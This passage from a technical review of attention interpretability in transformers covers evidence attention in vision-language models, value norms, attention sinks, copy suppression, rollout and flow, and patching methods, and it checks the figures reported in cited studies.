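These gains support the conclusion less strongly than they appear to. For four of the eight models, including the one that gained 11.1 points, extracting attention took too much memory, so the researchers used an attention map from Qwen2.5-VL-7B instead. Those gains show that one model's attention can help another, but not that the second model had already found the evidence. The new prompt also limited the model to words from the picture, which may by itself raise exact-match scores on datasets where the answers are text in the image. A different prompt that only instructed the model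 to attend to the evidence made almost no difference, but it lacked that restriction.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Magnifying What Matters*, found the same pattern in four models that read pages of text rendered as images. From the middle layers onwards, attention to the evidence rose sharply for right and wrong answers alike, with a modest gap between them. They then enlarged the true evidence to 1.5 times its normal size and put 1,000 HotpotQA questions to Qwen3-VL-8B again. The results, as shares of all questions, were:

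| | Right after enlarging | Wrong after enlarging |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 26.0% | 5.5% |
| Wrong before | 21.9% | 46.6% |

Accuracy therefore rose from 31.5% to 47.9%. The paper's text describes the 21.9% as a share of the wrong answers, but its table gives shares of all questions, so enlarging the evidence corrected about a third of the errors.

### Attention and correctness across questions

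Another test is whether models are more likely to succeed when they attend more to the right place. *Mind's Eye* (Sinha, Kanade and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of multiple-choice visual puzzles, such as mental rotation and paper folding. People averaged 80% on it, and the best models stayed below 50%. For 200 items, the researchers measured the final layer's attention, averaged over heads, to the picture of the correct option while the model reasoned.

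This attention had a correlation of 0.34 with correctness, accounting for about 12% of the variance. The correlation was 0.41 after a normalisation to remove background attention. Accuracy was reportedly only 35.7% among the quarter of items with the most attention to the correct option. This is hard to reconcile with a positive correlation, because the model answered 87 of all 200 items (43.5%) correctly. A quarter of 200 is also 50 items, and no whole number of correct answers out of 50 gives 35.7%. The correlation may be sound, but the quartile figure is weak evidence.

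In Sinha and colleagues' data, attention singled out the correct option only when the model answered correctly. In those cases, the correct option received 0.24 of the attention and the other options averaged 0.16. When the model was wrong, the option it chose received 0.18 and the correct one 0.17. Sinha and colleagues interpret their results as showing that models attend to the right place but cannot reason about what is there, but the data on errors do not support the claim that models attend to the right place. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, found that attention favoured the evidence even when the model answered incorrectly. The tasks may explain the difference, since finding a line of text that matches a question is easier than finding the one shape that is a rotation of another.

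The concentration of attention seems to matter even less for correctness. In *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks*, Mann, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured the number of clusters in the attention map and how widely the attention spread, across three models and 3,090 questions. The correlations with correctness were 0.001 and −0.012. These measures ignore whether the attention is on the right object, so they test only whether a sharp focus indicates a reliable answer. A classifier that Mann and colleagues trained on richer attention data did better, with an AUROC of 0.725 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Classifiers trained on the models' internal vectors reached more than 0.95 for two of the three models on one benchmark. Much of the information about whether an answer will be right therefore seems to lie outside the attention weights.

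Masking the 30% of image patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 points in LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 in PaliGemma, so the models need those parts of the image. To know whether attention had picked out the important patches, one would have to compare these drops with those from masking a random 30%.

### Did the model see the evidence?

A model may attend strongly to the evidence and still answer wrongly for several reasons, only some of which involve information that the model extracted but didn't use. The phrase "seeing but not believing" assumes that a model that attends to the evidence has extracted the information in it, and that assumption needs testing.

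One possible explanation is that the patches encode the evidence badly. Attention may fall on the right line of a page even though the vectors at that line do not specify its words. Enlarging the text changes those vectors as well as making the line more prominent, so the experiment by Zeng and colleagues cannot show whether the model lacked the information or failed to use it. Some of their other results suggest that poor encoding was part of the problem. They normally rendered pages with 9-pixel text, and when they enlarged the words that received the most attention, F1 on HotpotQA rose by 6.8 points on clean pages and 17.6 on blurred ones. Improved legibility would explain the larger gain on blurred pages.

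Alternatively, the information may reach the answer but be outweighed by something else. Liu and colleagues describe a model that attended to the right part of an image but answered "nano receiver", probably because the phrase often appears near the brand name "Logitech" in training data. This would be a true case of a model having evidence and not using it, but the attention map looks the same as it would if the text were illegible.

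The attention may also occur in layers too late to affect the answer. In *The Evidence Anchoring Boundary*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) edited the image content in the residual stream one layer at a time, with equal strength at every layer, and measured the change in the final yes-or-no answer. In all six models, the effect fell at some depth and stayed low. On questions they had not used to locate that depth, edits before it had 14 to 26 times the effect of edits after it. A late layer can therefore attend to an object even though editing the object's representation there hardly affects the answer. Zhou and colleagues tested one kind of edit, and others might have more effect in late layers. The concern is probably greater for Qwen2.5-VL-32B, where layers 49 to 56 of 64 located evidence best, than for LLaVA-1.5-7B, where layers 14 to 19 of 32 did.

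Averaging over heads adds to the uncertainty. In a layer with 32 heads, the average attention on the evidence is 0.02 if one head places 0.64 of its attention there and the rest place none, but also if every head places 0.02 there. In the first case, the answer depends on what a single head writes, and that head may write nothing relevant. Zeng and colleagues examined heads separately and found many in the upper half of the network that ranked evidence patches well, but their map doesn't show which of these heads affect the answer.

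### What the coefficients leave unexplained

Learned coefficients largely solve the averaging problem. A head whose attention is unrelated to the output can get a coefficient near zero, and a copy-suppression head like 10.7 in GPT-2 small can get a negative one, so it need not count in favour of the names it attends to. Unlike raw attention weights, the coefficients are fitted to measured effects, so a high score for a source gives a reason to believe that removing it would change the output.

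A large coefficient does not show that a head moved the information, because Cohen-Wang and colleagues blocked sources rather than individual heads. A head can get a large coefficient simply because it attends to the same places as the heads that do move the information. If two heads have nearly the same attention pattern, the fit can divide the credit between them in many ways without changing its predictions. The coefficients also do not show why a head attended to a source or what later layers did with the content.

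AT2 also uses the same coefficient for a head on every token and every text, although in the exact sum for a single head, the effect per unit of attention weight depends on the vector at the attended position. A fixed coefficient works well for ranking sources across many examples, but it can fail badly on a particular example. If a head with a large coefficient attends strongly to a position whose value vector is close to zero, that position still gets a high score.

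## What an attended position passes on: values, sinks and mixed tokens

Heads often attend heavily to positions that pass on almost nothing. BERT, a Google transformer that reads a text in both directions at once, gives much of its attention to the separator token that ends each passage. Clark and colleagues found that changing those weights hardly affects BERT's predictions, and suggested that a head attends to the separator when it has nothing to add. The weights alone cannot confirm this, because what a head moves also depends on the values. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) re-examined this work in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*.

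### Weight times value

Kobayashi and colleagues measured the norm (length) of the vector each source position adds to a head's output, $\|a_{ij} f(x_j)\|$, where $f(x) = (xW_V + b_V)\,W_O$ is the transformed value. They call this norm-based analysis.

They applied it to 992 Wikipedia passages in BERT-base, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. Within a head, the length of $f(x)$ typically varied by about 22% around its average, but in one head in layer 2 it ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. For the separator, the rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69, so the heads that attended to it most tended to receive the shortest vectors from it, which kept the products small. The correlation was weaker for commas and full stops (−0.25) and close to zero for ordinary words (−0.06). This supports the idea that attention to the separator mostly adds little to a head's output. BERT also seems to reduce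 the contribution of common words through their values. Rarer words tended to have longer transformed vectors (a correlation of 0.75), while frequency and attention weight were almost unrelated (0.06).

Translation is a test with known answers, because people have marked which German word corresponds to which English one. Kobayashi and colleagues trained translation models and matched each English word to the German word with the highest attention weight. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with weights and 25.0% with norms, which was slightly better than a standard alignment program (28.4%). Averaged over all layers, the error rates were 68.5% for weights and 60.4% for norms, so using norms did not fix the layers that aligned words badly.

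A norm also doesn't measure a vector's direction. Suppose that a head attends to position A with a weight of 0.9 and to position B with a weight of 0.1. Per unit of weight, A's value adds 0.1 to the logit difference and B's adds −3.0, so their contributions are +0.09 and −0.30. If the transformed values have lengths 4 and 5, the norm measure gives 3.6 for A and 0.5 for B. Like the attention weights, it ranks A above B, although B has the larger effect on the logit difference. Most of A's vector lies in directions that don't affect this difference.

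That part of the vector can still affect later heads and MLPs. The norm is therefore more useful for an early head whose output other components read, and the contribution to the logit difference is better for a head that writes the answer itself.

### Attention sinks

The separator token in BERT is an attention sink, a position that receives the attention a head does not use elsewhere. In current language models, the sink is usually the first token. A head's attention weights must sum to 1, so it cannot attend to nothing, but it can come close by attending to a position whose value vector is very small.

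Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, worked out how small that value has to be. Let the sink receive a weight of at least $1-\epsilon$, let the head's output have length at most $\delta$, and let no value vector be longer than $V_{\max}$. The other positions together can add or cancel at most $\epsilon V_{\max}$, so the sink's value $v_s$ must satisfy

$$\|v_s\| \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\epsilon}$$

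If the sink receives 95% of the attention and the output is at most 1% as long as the longest value vector, the sink's value vector can be at most about 6% as long as the longest one.

According to *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), the first token's keys and values in language models are much shorter than those of other tokens. An attention score depends on the lengths of the query and key and on the angle between them. The first token's short key would normally produce a low score, but it points in nearly the same direction as the queries, which raises the score.

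*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that softmax transformers cannot do some tasks without a sink. In the task it studies, each sequence starts with a marker that has no content, and one later token is a trigger. The model must output the average of the content vectors so far at the trigger, and zero everywhere else. Any one-layer softmax model that gets close to zero error has to put almost all its attention on the start marker at every position except the trigger. If it attended to content tokens at those positions, its OV circuit would have to turn them into almost nothing to output zero, but the same circuit has to pass on their content at the trigger. For models with more layers, the proof guarantees a sink only at some position in at least one layer. If the attention weights need not sum to 1, as in a variant that replaces softmax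 with a cut-off at zero, a head can solve the task with no attention on the marker.

The proof covers a task designed to need an off state, so it does not show that every observed sink provides one. Ran-Milo cites two real heads that do behave this way. One, in Gemma 7B, responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token. The other, in Llama 2-7B, is active on computer code and dormant on Wikipedia text. Attention to a sink can also act as a switch in few-shot classification. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that sinks also keep a model from mixing too much information between positions. This is compatible with the off-state explanation, because a head that writes nothing does not mix information between positions.

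Other sinks do pass something on. Fesser and colleagues examined vision transformers, which process patches of an image, and found two groups of sinks with similar attention patterns in the same model. In one group, mostly in early and middle layers, the sink's value vector was less than a fifth of the usual length. In the other, mostly in deeper layers, the value vector had normal length and the head added nearly the same vector to every position.

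The researchers then changed the sinks and measured the effect on the model's final vectors. For the first group, setting the sink's value to zero had little effect, but giving it an ordinary value or removing the attention to it had much more. Removing the attention without redistributing it would be the same as setting the value to zero, so the extra effect of removing it must come from the freed attention going to other positions. Blocking attention to a position can therefore change the output even when that position passed on nothing.

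For the second group, setting the value to zero changed the final vectors substantially, but replacing it with the sink's value from another image changed them far less. These sinks seem to add a nearly constant vector, so they too pass on little about the image. Language models may not contain the same two groups in the same proportions. The balance also depends on the architecture. When Fesser and colleagues trained a model with gates that can switch heads off, idle sinks fell from 0.25 per image to zero, while sinks in the second group rose from 0.09 to 3.80.

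Sinks make small weights hard to judge by eye. Suppose a head puts 0.95 of its attention on the first token, 0.04 on "Mary" and 0.01 elsewhere. If the first token's value vector is close to zero, most of what the head writes probably comes from "Mary". Some plots leave out the first token and rescale the rest, which would give "Mary" a weight of 0.8. The rescaled plot shows the main source correctly but not how little the head writes.

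### Attention that lowers a score

Even a large value in a direction that matters can make the model less likely to predict the attended word. In GPT-2 small, the name movers and the negative name movers both attend to names. Wang and colleagues compared each name mover's attention to a name with how strongly its output favoured that name, and found a correlation above 0.81 over 500 prompts. The more the negative name movers attended to a name, the more strongly their output counted against it.

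*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studies one of these negative heads, 10.7, on ordinary web text. According to the paper, earlier layers predict that a word from the context will come next, and head 10.7 then attends to the earlier occurrence of that word and lowers its score. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict "love" again. The head attends to "love" and suppresses it, which makes "war" more probable.

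They tested the last step by passing each vocabulary token through the first MLP, the head's OV circuit and the unembedding. For 84.70% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten whose scores fell most. In real text, where the head's inputs are less clean, this held for 78.24% of the cases with strong attention. To test the attention step, they built a query from each token's output vector and compared it with the keys of all tokens. The same token got the highest attention score in 95.72% of cases, so the head attends to tokens the model is about to predict.

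To measure how much of the head's behaviour this covers, they kept only the part of its output that lowered the score of an attended token, and only for the 5% of context tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point. They replaced the rest with averages. This preserved 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the output distribution across the web text. The remaining 23.1% may involve other functions or cases that the simplified test captures poorly.

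In the prompt about Mary and John, head 10.7 attends to "Mary" because the name movers have already made "Mary" likely. Its attention is therefore good evidence of which answer the model is likely to give, but the head makes that answer less likely. Someone who saw its attention track the model's answers across many prompts could mistakenly conclude that the head produces them.

### When many patterns give the same output

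Different attention weights can also give the same head output. For example, if three positions have the scalar values 1, 2 and 3, the weights (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) give 0.25 + 1 + 0.75 = 2, and the weights (0.5, 0, 0.5) give 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. The middle position gets the most attention in the first case and none in the second.

Real values are vectors, which makes such coincidences rarer in short texts but unavoidable in long ones. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, gave the general condition. Let $n$ be the number of positions a head can attend to, and $d_v$ the length of its value vectors. A change $\tilde a$ to the weights leaves the output the same if

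$$\sum_j \tilde a_j\, f(x_j) = 0, \qquad \sum_j \tilde a_j = 0, \qquad a_j + \tilde a_j \ge 0 \text{ for every } j$$

The transformed values span at most $d_v$ dimensions, so the first condition imposes at most $d_v$ independent constraints, and the second adds one more. If $n > d_v + 1$, at least $n - d_v - 1$ independent directions of change remain. Softmax weights are always above zero, so a small enough step in any of those directions also meets the third condition. But if nearly all the attention is on one position, the largest allowed step can be tiny.

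GPT-2 small has value vectors of length 64, so at the thousandth position of a text, a head's attention weights could vary in at least 935 independent directions without changing its output. The prompt about Mary and John has only 14 tokens, so different weights would give a different output unless the value vectors happen to be linearly dependent.

*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) argues that alternative weights should count only if the head's own queries and keys could produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter had raised much the same objection to Jain and Wallace, and the same reply applies. If the output stays the same under weights that leave out X, the head did not need to attend to X, however those weights arise.

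The actual pattern is still meaningful when other patterns would give the same output. The model computed one set of weights, and the contributions that follow from it are facts about that run. Two patterns that give the same output on one input can also give different outputs on another. If the middle value in the example changes from 2 to 4, the first set of weights gives 3 and the second still gives 2. An experiment that changes the values can therefore distinguish patterns that originally gave the same output.

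Brunner and colleagues also proposed removing the part of a pattern that has no effect. The remainder, called effective attention, equals the raw attention for texts of up to 64 tokens in BERT and diverges from it as texts grow longer. In the middle layers, effective attention lacks the raw attention's peak at the separator. But its entries can be negative, so one cannot read them as shares. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) accepts that non-uniqueness is a problem for long inputs and proposes a version whose weights still sum to 1.

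Direct evidence that patterns can matter also comes from *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used small models from the Pythia family, which has published checkpoints from throughout training. For tasks such as indirect object identification, they found the first checkpoint at which a model could do the task and compared it with the one before. They then imposed the later checkpoint's attention patterns on up to 16 heads of the earlier one, without changing its parameters. This recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints in the probability of the correct word. The researchers chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt, which probably exaggerates the recovery somewhat.

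### Positions that hold more than their own word

So far, a value has stood for the word at its position, but after the first layer this is only partly true. For 408 short texts, Brunner and colleagues measured how strongly the vector at each position in BERT responded to small changes in each input token, then calculated each token's share of the total response. The position's own token had a median share of 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the sixth layer, 18% of positions responded more to some other token than to their own.

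The original word is usually still recoverable. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map that identified the original token in the sentence for 93% of final-layer vectors. So a heatmap label such as "comma" or "Mary" correctly identifies the token a vector started from, but it may describe only a small part of what the vector contains by a later layer.

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) compares a head's output in one context with the output expected from averages over a large body of text. Part of the difference comes from the head attending in an unusual way, and part comes from content that the values it reads have taken on from their context. An attention pattern can show only the first part. Early in the training of Pythia models, replacing every head's behaviour with its average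 left the loss on real text unchanged. The replacement began to raise the loss later in training, as values absorbed more from their surroundings.

### Attention rollout and attention flow

One response to mixing is to trace attention back through all the layers to the original tokens. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to do it. Both average the heads in each layer and then allow for the residual stream, which carries each position's own vector forward. If $W$ is the averaged pattern and $I$ the identity matrix, the adjusted pattern is

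$$A = 0.5\,W + 0.5\,I$$

Attention rollout treats each entry of $A$ as the fraction of information that passes from one position to another. It multiplies the fractions along each path from an input token to a final position and adds up the products, which is the same as multiplying the matrices of all layers. Attention flow treats the entries as capacities and computes the largest amount that could flow from the token to the final position.

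Consider a two-layer model and three tokens: "hates", a comma and a final token. In layer 1, the comma attends to "hates" with a weight of 0.6 and to itself with 0.4, while the final token gives "hates" and the comma 0.2 each and itself 0.6. In layer 2, the final token gives 0.8 to the comma and 0.1 to each of the others. After the adjustment, the final token draws on "hates" directly (0.05), through the comma (0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12) and through what it had already gathered in layer 1 (0.55 × 0.1 = 0.055). Rollout adds these to 0.225. For all three tokens:

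| | "hates" | Comma | Final token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention in layer 2 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Rollout | 0.225 | 0.335 | 0.44 |
| Flow | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

Flow scores do not sum to 1, and they tend to be more even because the smallest attention weight on a path limits its flow without shrinking it further at each step.

Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word with a placeholder and measured how much the prediction changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the last layer's raw attention, 0.71 with rollout and 0.70 with flow. On a sentiment model based on BERT, however, all three had correlations of only 0.09 to 0.14 with another measure, input gradients. The high correlations for rollout and flow may therefore be partly due to the small model and the simple task.

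Both methods use only attention weights. They treat a sink with an empty value like any other source, and they cannot represent a head that suppresses the word it attends to, because attention weights are never negative. They also leave out the MLPs and normalisation, and assume that each layer's input and its attention output matter equally. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore uses rollout to describe how attention could spread information, and does not claim that it tracks the actual vectors.

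In models that read from left to right, early tokens accumulate high scores simply because every later position can attend to them. Abnar and Zuidema recommended correcting for this before using rollout or flow on such models. *AtMan* (2023) tried an adapted rollout on generative models and compared it with its own method, which changes the attention scores and measures the effect on the output. On the question-answering dataset SQuAD, rollout had a mean average precision of 23.1, against 73.7 for *AtMan*'s method. These scores measure agreement with labelled evidence, so they test plausibility more than faithfulness, but the gap is large. Flow required too much compute to run on large language models.

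Later methods include more of the network. Mondal and Jagtap (2026), in *In Transformer We Trust?*, describe one by Chefer and colleagues that starts from a chosen output and passes relevance scores backwards, through the residual connections and nonlinear steps as well as the attention. It can produce a different map for each possible answer, which rollout cannot. (Mondal and Jagtap write that rollout ignores residual connections, but Abnar and Zuidema did include them, at a fixed share of one half.)

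Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026), in *LIG*, divide each layer of BERT into two steps. The first goes from the tokens to the output of each head. The second goes from the heads to the next layer's vector and includes the residual connection, LayerNorm and the MLP. For each step, they move the input gradually from a baseline to its real value and add up the gradients, so that the contributions sum to the total change. They then multiply the two sets of contributions and check whether the result agrees with a measurement of the whole layer at once. The agreement depends strongly on the baseline chosen for the attention step. Like the norm measure, their scores describe how far a vector moved but do not show whether the movement favoured a particular answer.

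### A comma that stores a sentiment

Even if we knew how much of "hates" reached the comma, we would not know what the comma contains. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found that models collect the sentiment of a phrase at positions with no sentiment of their own, such as punctuation. They call this the summarization motif. In GPT-2 small, for instance, heads 7.1 and 7.5 write the sentiment of a film review to the last occurrence of "movie", and later heads read it from there.

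The main test gave Pythia-2.8b short stories in which one character hates parties, another loves them, and both receive an invitation to a gala. The model had to predict whether one of them feels "excited" or "nervous". Heads that carried the relevant information attended mainly to the comma after that character's preference, and less to the words before it.

Tigges and colleagues froze all attention patterns so that the model could not respond by attending elsewhere. They then replaced value vectors with those from a prompt where the preferences were reversed. Replacing the values of the whole phrase lowered the logit difference by 75%, compared with 38% for only the words before the comma and 37% for only the commas. About half of the effect therefore came through the commas, even though the words "loves" and "hates" were still available to the model.

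The share grew with distance. In a version that used full stops, replacing their values had 0.29 times the effect of replacing the preceding phrases. This ratio rose to 1.15 when 22 tokens of irrelevant text followed each phrase. This suggests that summary tokens matter more in long prompts, although 22 tokens is still a short distance.

The same thing happens in natural text. Tigges and colleagues found a single direction in Pythia-2.8b's residual stream along which positive and negative words differ. They then tested the model on film-review sentences that contained a comma and that it had classified correctly. Removing the direction at every token lowered accuracy from 100% to 62%, where guessing would give about 50%. Removing it only at commas lowered accuracy to 82%, nearly half of the full drop. Removing random directions changed the results by less than 1%.

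Kobayashi and colleagues found that attention to commas and full stops in BERT passed on little information. A heavily attended punctuation mark can pass on almost nothing, or it can hold the meaning of a whole clause, and the attention pattern looks the same in both cases.

### Checks on an attended position

Suppose someone explains an output by a head's attention to a word X. The following checks test whether the head passed on information about X, and each can fail in a different way.

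1. Multiply the weight on every position by what its value adds to the logit difference per unit of weight. The explanation fails if X is far from the largest term or has the wrong sign. For a head that mainly feeds later components, compare norms instead.
2. Run the head on unrelated prompts. If the same position attracts most of the attention each time, copy in its value from one of those prompts while keeping the pattern fixed. If the output stays the same, the position supplies a constant or nothing at all.
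3. Pass many different words through the head's OV circuit and record how often it raises the score of the word it reads. A head that usually lowers that score cannot support X by attending to it, and a head with no consistent effect needs some other explanation.
4. If the head can attend to more positions than its value vectors have dimensions, search for the set of weights that gives X the least attention while leaving the head's output unchanged. A computer can solve this exactly as a linear programme. If the minimum is zero, the head did not need to attend to X to write what it wrote.
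5. Prepare a second prompt that differs only in X. With the patterns frozen, copy in the values from X's own position, then separately those from the punctuation and nouns that follow it. If the first change does little and the second does a lot, the head received the information about X from another position. If neither has much effect, the head probably did not pass on that information.

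## Testing an attention pattern by intervention

A head can attend to X and pass on information about X without changing the answer. Later components may not use the information, or another head may already have supplied it. We need ablation or patching to test whether the head's output raised the score of Y.

Either intervention can target a whole head, the attention between two positions, one connection between two components, or a head's pattern and values separately. Narrower targets support more specific claims, but they require a better idea of where to look.

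### Whole heads

Ablating a whole head is the coarsest test. If the logit difference falls, the loss of information about X may not be the cause, because the head's output mixes values from every position it attended to. If nothing changes, the model could do without this head on this prompt. The head may still have contributed to the model's output in the normal run, since other heads can carry the same information and later ones can compensate for its loss.

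### Attention between two positions

Attention knockout blocks the route from one position to another. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, used it to study prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should continue with "Apple". To stop position $i$ from attending to position $j$, they changed the attention score before the softmax:

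$$s_{ij}^{h} = -\infty \quad \text{for every head } h \text{ in the layer}$$

Blocking attention from $i$ to $j$ makes that weight exactly zero, and the other weights from $i$ grow so that the total is still 1. Geva and colleagues blocked attention across windows of 9 layers in a 48-layer GPT-2 and 5 layers in the 28-layer GPT-J. They tested each model on about 1,200 prompts it had answered correctly.

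Blocking the last position's attention to the subject ("Beats Music") lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%, with the largest effect in the middle and upper layers. Blocking its attention to the other words lowered the probability by 35% to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. Information about the relation ("is owned by") therefore seems to reach the last position before information about the subject does.

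A drop shows that some head in the window carried information needed for the answer, but not which head or what information. A null result is harder to interpret, because the information can move to another position before the blocked layers. If it has already moved to a comma, as in the stories that Tigges and colleagues used, the last position can still read it from there.

Knockout also redistributes attention. Suppose a head gives the first token a weight of 0.90, "Mary" 0.09 and everything else 0.01. Blocking the first token raises the weight on "Mary" to 0.90, so the head writes ten times as much from that position. Setting the weight to zero after the softmax, without rescaling the others, avoids this but can make the head's output vector unusually short. If both versions lower the logit difference, redistribution probably doesn't explain the drop.

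*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) uses "knockout" in a second sense, to mean blocking the whole output of an attention or MLP layer. It found that in Qwen models, early attention layers contribute more than MLPs to recalling a fact at the subject's last token. Geva and colleagues had credited mainly the early MLPs in the models they studied, so results from one model family may not hold in another.

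### One connection between two components

Path patching tests whether one component affects another. In their work on indirect object identification, Wang and colleagues tested the connection from a sending head to a receiving head as follows:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on an altered one, and record the activations.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output from the altered prompt. Hold all other heads at their original outputs, but let the MLPs and normalisation recompute. Record the receiver's new query, key or value.
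3. Run the original prompt once more, replacing only that query, key or value with the recorded one, and measure the logit difference.

If the logit difference changes, the sender affects the answer through that input of the receiver, with no other head in between. The signal may still pass through MLPs, because step 2 recomputes them. If the logit difference does not change, the sender may act through a different head or a different input of the receiver.

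*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod et al., 2023) extended the method to any set of paths and used it to test the standard account of induction heads. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. In the simplest account, its query depends only on the current token, its value only on the token it copies, and its key only on a previous-token head in an earlier layer.

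They tested this in a model with two attention layers and no MLPs. They kept the paths named in the account and replaced the input to every other path into the two induction heads with unrelated text. They then measured how closely the loss on each token matched the original. A score of 100% means a perfect match, and 0% means the account does no better than treating the induction heads as irrelevant.

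| Part of the account | Simplest version | With more first-layer paths |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 64% | 86% |
| Query | 49% | 73% |
| Key | 53% | 56% |
| All three together | 28% | 49% |

The second version also lets other first-layer heads process the same tokens, but it still explains only about half of the effect. The heads' attention patterns looked like those of induction heads, so an explanation can predict a pattern well and still leave out much of what determines the output.

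### The pattern and the values

Changing the prompt usually changes both where a head attends and what it reads there. Let $a_j$ be the attention weights and $v_j$ the transformed values on one prompt, and $a'_j$ and $v'_j$ those on another of the same length. The difference between the head's two outputs is then

$$\sum_j (a'_j - a_j)\,v_j \;+\; \sum_j a_j\,(v'_j - v_j) \;+\; \sum_j (a'_j - a_j)(v'_j - v_j)$$

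Patching in the new pattern while holding the values fixed produces the first sum, and patching in the new values while holding the pattern fixed produces the second. The third sum appears only when both change.

If replacing a head's attention pattern while keeping its values changes the answer, then where the head attends matters for those values. If the answer stays the same, the head may have no effect on this prompt, or the positions it attends to under the two patterns may hold interchangeable content. If keeping the original pattern but using values from another prompt changes the answer, the head passed on something that the answer needed and that differs between the two prompts. If this doesn't change the answer, the answer may still have needed content that both prompts share.

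In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda describes name movers as heads that mainly compute where to attend and then copy. For such a head, most of the effect of changing which name repeats should come from its attention pattern.

GPT-2 small has 144 heads and a 14-token prompt has 105 pairs of positions, so testing every attention weight separately would take 15,120 runs. Nanda's method, attribution patching, instead estimates each effect by multiplying the change in an activation by the gradient of the output measure. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effects for every activation. On the task with Mary and John, the estimates were good for head outputs, queries, keys, values and patterns, but poor for the whole residual stream. They can also miss the effect of a weight that starts near 0 or 1, where the gradient is close to zero. Attribution patching is therefore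 useful for choosing which patches to run in full.

### Routing and content in few-shot prompts

A few-shot prompt shows a model several examples of a task, followed by a new input. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) studied how six Gemma and Llama models use these examples. In some prompts, about two thirds of the examples were ambiguous. For instance, "let: let" fits both putting a verb in the past tense and copying it, while "make: made" fits only the past tense.

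When the examples could attend to earlier examples, the last position attended more to the unambiguous ones. In Gemma-2-2b, on a past-tense task with ten examples, the unambiguous examples' share of that attention rose from 32% to 61%. Attention between examples could improve the answer either by directing the last position's attention to better examples (routing) or by changing the information the last position receives from them (content).

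To separate the two, Wang, Wang and colleagues recorded queries, keys and values from the normal model and from a version in which the examples could not attend to one another. They then combined queries and keys from one version with values from the other in every head, but only for the last token's attention.

For each combination, they added up the outputs of 20 to 70 heads known to carry information about the task. They inserted this sum, called a function vector, into the residual stream of prompts without examples. $F(QK,V)$ is the best accuracy they reached over a range of layers and strengths. A 1 in the formulas stands for activations from the normal model and a 0 for activations from the version without exchange:

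$$\phi_{QK} = \tfrac12\big[F(1,0)-F(0,0)\big] + \tfrac12\big[F(1,1)-F(0,1)\big]$$

$$\phi_{V} = \tfrac12\big[F(0,1)-F(0,0)\big] + \tfrac12\big[F(1,1)-F(1,0)\big]$$

These are Shapley values, which average the gain from a change over the possible orders of making the changes. They always add up to the total gain, $F(1,1)-F(0,0)$. (The paper says that this holds when the effects are additive, but the other terms cancel in every case.)

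The split doesn't show how much routing and content depend on each other. Suppose that $F(0,0)$, $F(1,0)$ and $F(0,1)$ are all 0.40, and $F(1,1)$ is 0.80. The split assigns 0.20 each to routing and content, although neither helps alone. It would assign the same values if either change alone raised accuracy to 0.60 and both together still raised it to 0.80. Reports of the split should therefore include all four outcomes.

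The experiment had 180 ambiguous configurations, one for each combination of six models, five tasks, three numbers of examples and two orders. Wang, Wang and colleagues counted routing or content as active if its share was at least 0.05. Routing was active in 146 configurations and content in 56.

| Active | Ambiguous tasks | Ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Routing only | 93 | 25 |
| Content only | 3 | 5 |
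| Both | 53 | 12 |
| Neither | 31 | 48 |
| Total | 180 | 90 |

This is good evidence that attention patterns can affect the result. The counts leave out harmful effects, because a change that lowered accuracy counts as inactive. That matters most for content, whose effects ranged from helpful to harmful. The experiment also changed the patterns of all heads together, so it doesn't show that any one head's pattern was responsible.

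### What to put in place of an activation

Suppose a head adds 3.0 to the logit difference on one prompt, 2.0 on average, and 0.5 on a second prompt. If we count only its direct contribution, replacing its output on the first prompt with zero lowers the logit difference by 3.0, replacing it with the average output lowers it by 1.0, and replacing it with the output from the second prompt lowers it by 2.5. All three numbers are correct, but the first measures everything the head adds, the second measures what it adds beyond its usual output, and the third measures what depends on the difference between the two prompts.

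Zeros and averages may also be vectors that the head would never produce. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer activations from another prompt for this reason, as does *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). The second prompt then determines what the test can detect. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" can reveal components that distinguish the two politicians, but not those that establish that the answer is a country, because the model needs them equally for both prompts. The choice of replacement may even change which circuit a search recovers, as Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues note in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026).

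### Removing and adding information

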